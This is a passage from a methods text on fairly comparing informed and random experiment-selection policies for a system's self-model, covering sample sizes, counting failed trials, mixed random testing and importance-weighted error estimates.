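Zhang's study is a good model for the first two steps. The new bodies had different shapes from those used in development, and Zhang chose them all before damaging any. To count as beating random search, the informed method had to meet several criteria, including a better result on at least 42 of the 75 bodies and a confidence interval entirely above zero. Zhang added some rival methods after seeing the informed method's results and reported those comparisons separately.

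The number of runs depends on the size of the difference that matters. Let d be the average difference between the two policies on the same system, and s the standard deviation of that difference. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, the number of systems should be about:

7.85 × (s/d)²

This gives 31 systems if d is half of s, but 196 if d is a fifth of s. The 30 runs of Experiment B could therefore reliably detect only fairly large differences.

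Step 6 requires enough interacting cases. A random set of 50 pairs from Tomaszewski's network would include only about one of the six redundant or synergistic pairs. In an artificial network, the tester can deliberately hold out more of them. In a real network, the tester could plant backups by duplicating components, or run a large random search for interactions before the comparison. Using only the interactions that one policy had found would favour that policy.

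The decisions in step 7 should occur about as often as they would in practice, because the ranking can depend on the mix, as it did in Experiment C.

For step 8, the resources counted for the policy should include those used for training, scoring candidates and any trial runs like ACE's. Failed tests must count too. Zhang kept every simulation that became unstable, and these made up about 4 of the informed method's 1,350 trials and 15 of random search's. Leaving them out would have made random search look better than it was. But if only the informed policy has to respect a safety limit, a lower rate of harm shows that the limit works but doesn't show that the policy chooses better experiments.

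### Keeping some tests random

A mixed policy chooses a fixed share of tests, r, at random and the rest by their estimated value. This limits how many extra tests a bad selection rule can require. If extra results never make the self-model worse, the mixed policy needs at most 1/r times as many tests as random selection. If the tests chosen by value also work as well as they would alone, it needs at most 1/(1 − r) times as many as choosing every test by value. With half the tests random, both factors are 2. With 20% random, they are 5 and 1.25, so the system needs few extra tests if the value estimates are good but may need many more than random selection if they are bad.

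However, extra results can make a self-model worse if they are unrepresentative. The system can check for this by fitting one self-model to all the results and another to only the results from randomly selected experiments. It should record both models' predictions before each new randomly selected experiment and use whichever model has been more accurate.

Even a few random tests can reveal whether the self-model's predicted ranges are far too narrow. If 11 of 56 tests are random and each range should contain the result 90% of the time, about one of those 11 results should fall outside its range. If the ranges actually contain only half of the results, five or six will fall outside. The informed tests are less suitable for this check because the policy chose them for being unusual.

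### Correcting for a biased sample

A system can also correct for the bias in its informed tests if it knows how likely it was to choose each one. Suppose 76 of 276 pairs look like possible backups, and the policy assigns 40 of its 50 tests to random pairs from this group and 10 to random pairs from the rest. The self-model's average error is 0.05 on the first group and 0.01 on the second.

The plain average error over the 50 tests, 0.042, is too high because difficult pairs are over-represented. The system corrects this by weighting each result by the number of pairs it represents, which is 76/40 = 1.9 in the first group and 200/10 = 20 in the second. The weighted average, 0.021, is the right figure for the whole network.

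The correction makes the estimate noisier, because ten results carry most of the weight. The usual formula for the effective sample size is:

(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 276² / 4,144 = 18

If the errors vary equally in both groups, the 50 tests therefore estimate the overall average about as precisely as 18 random ones would.

Weighting cannot correct for pairs that the policy had no chance of choosing. A rule that always tests the highest-scoring pair excludes many pairs this way, but choosing some tests at random gives every pair a chance. If 20% of the draws are random, every pair has at least a fifth of the chance it would have under random selection, so no result needs more than five times its normal weight.

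The weights are harder to calculate when the probabilities change after every result and the system never repeats a test. Sebastian Farquhar, Yarin Gal and Tom Rainforth derived weights for this case in 2021. They also found that removing the bias from the training data can make a flexible model worse when data are scarce. A system should therefore use the weights to estimate its average error, but use them in training only if they improve its predictions of the results of new, randomly chosen tests.
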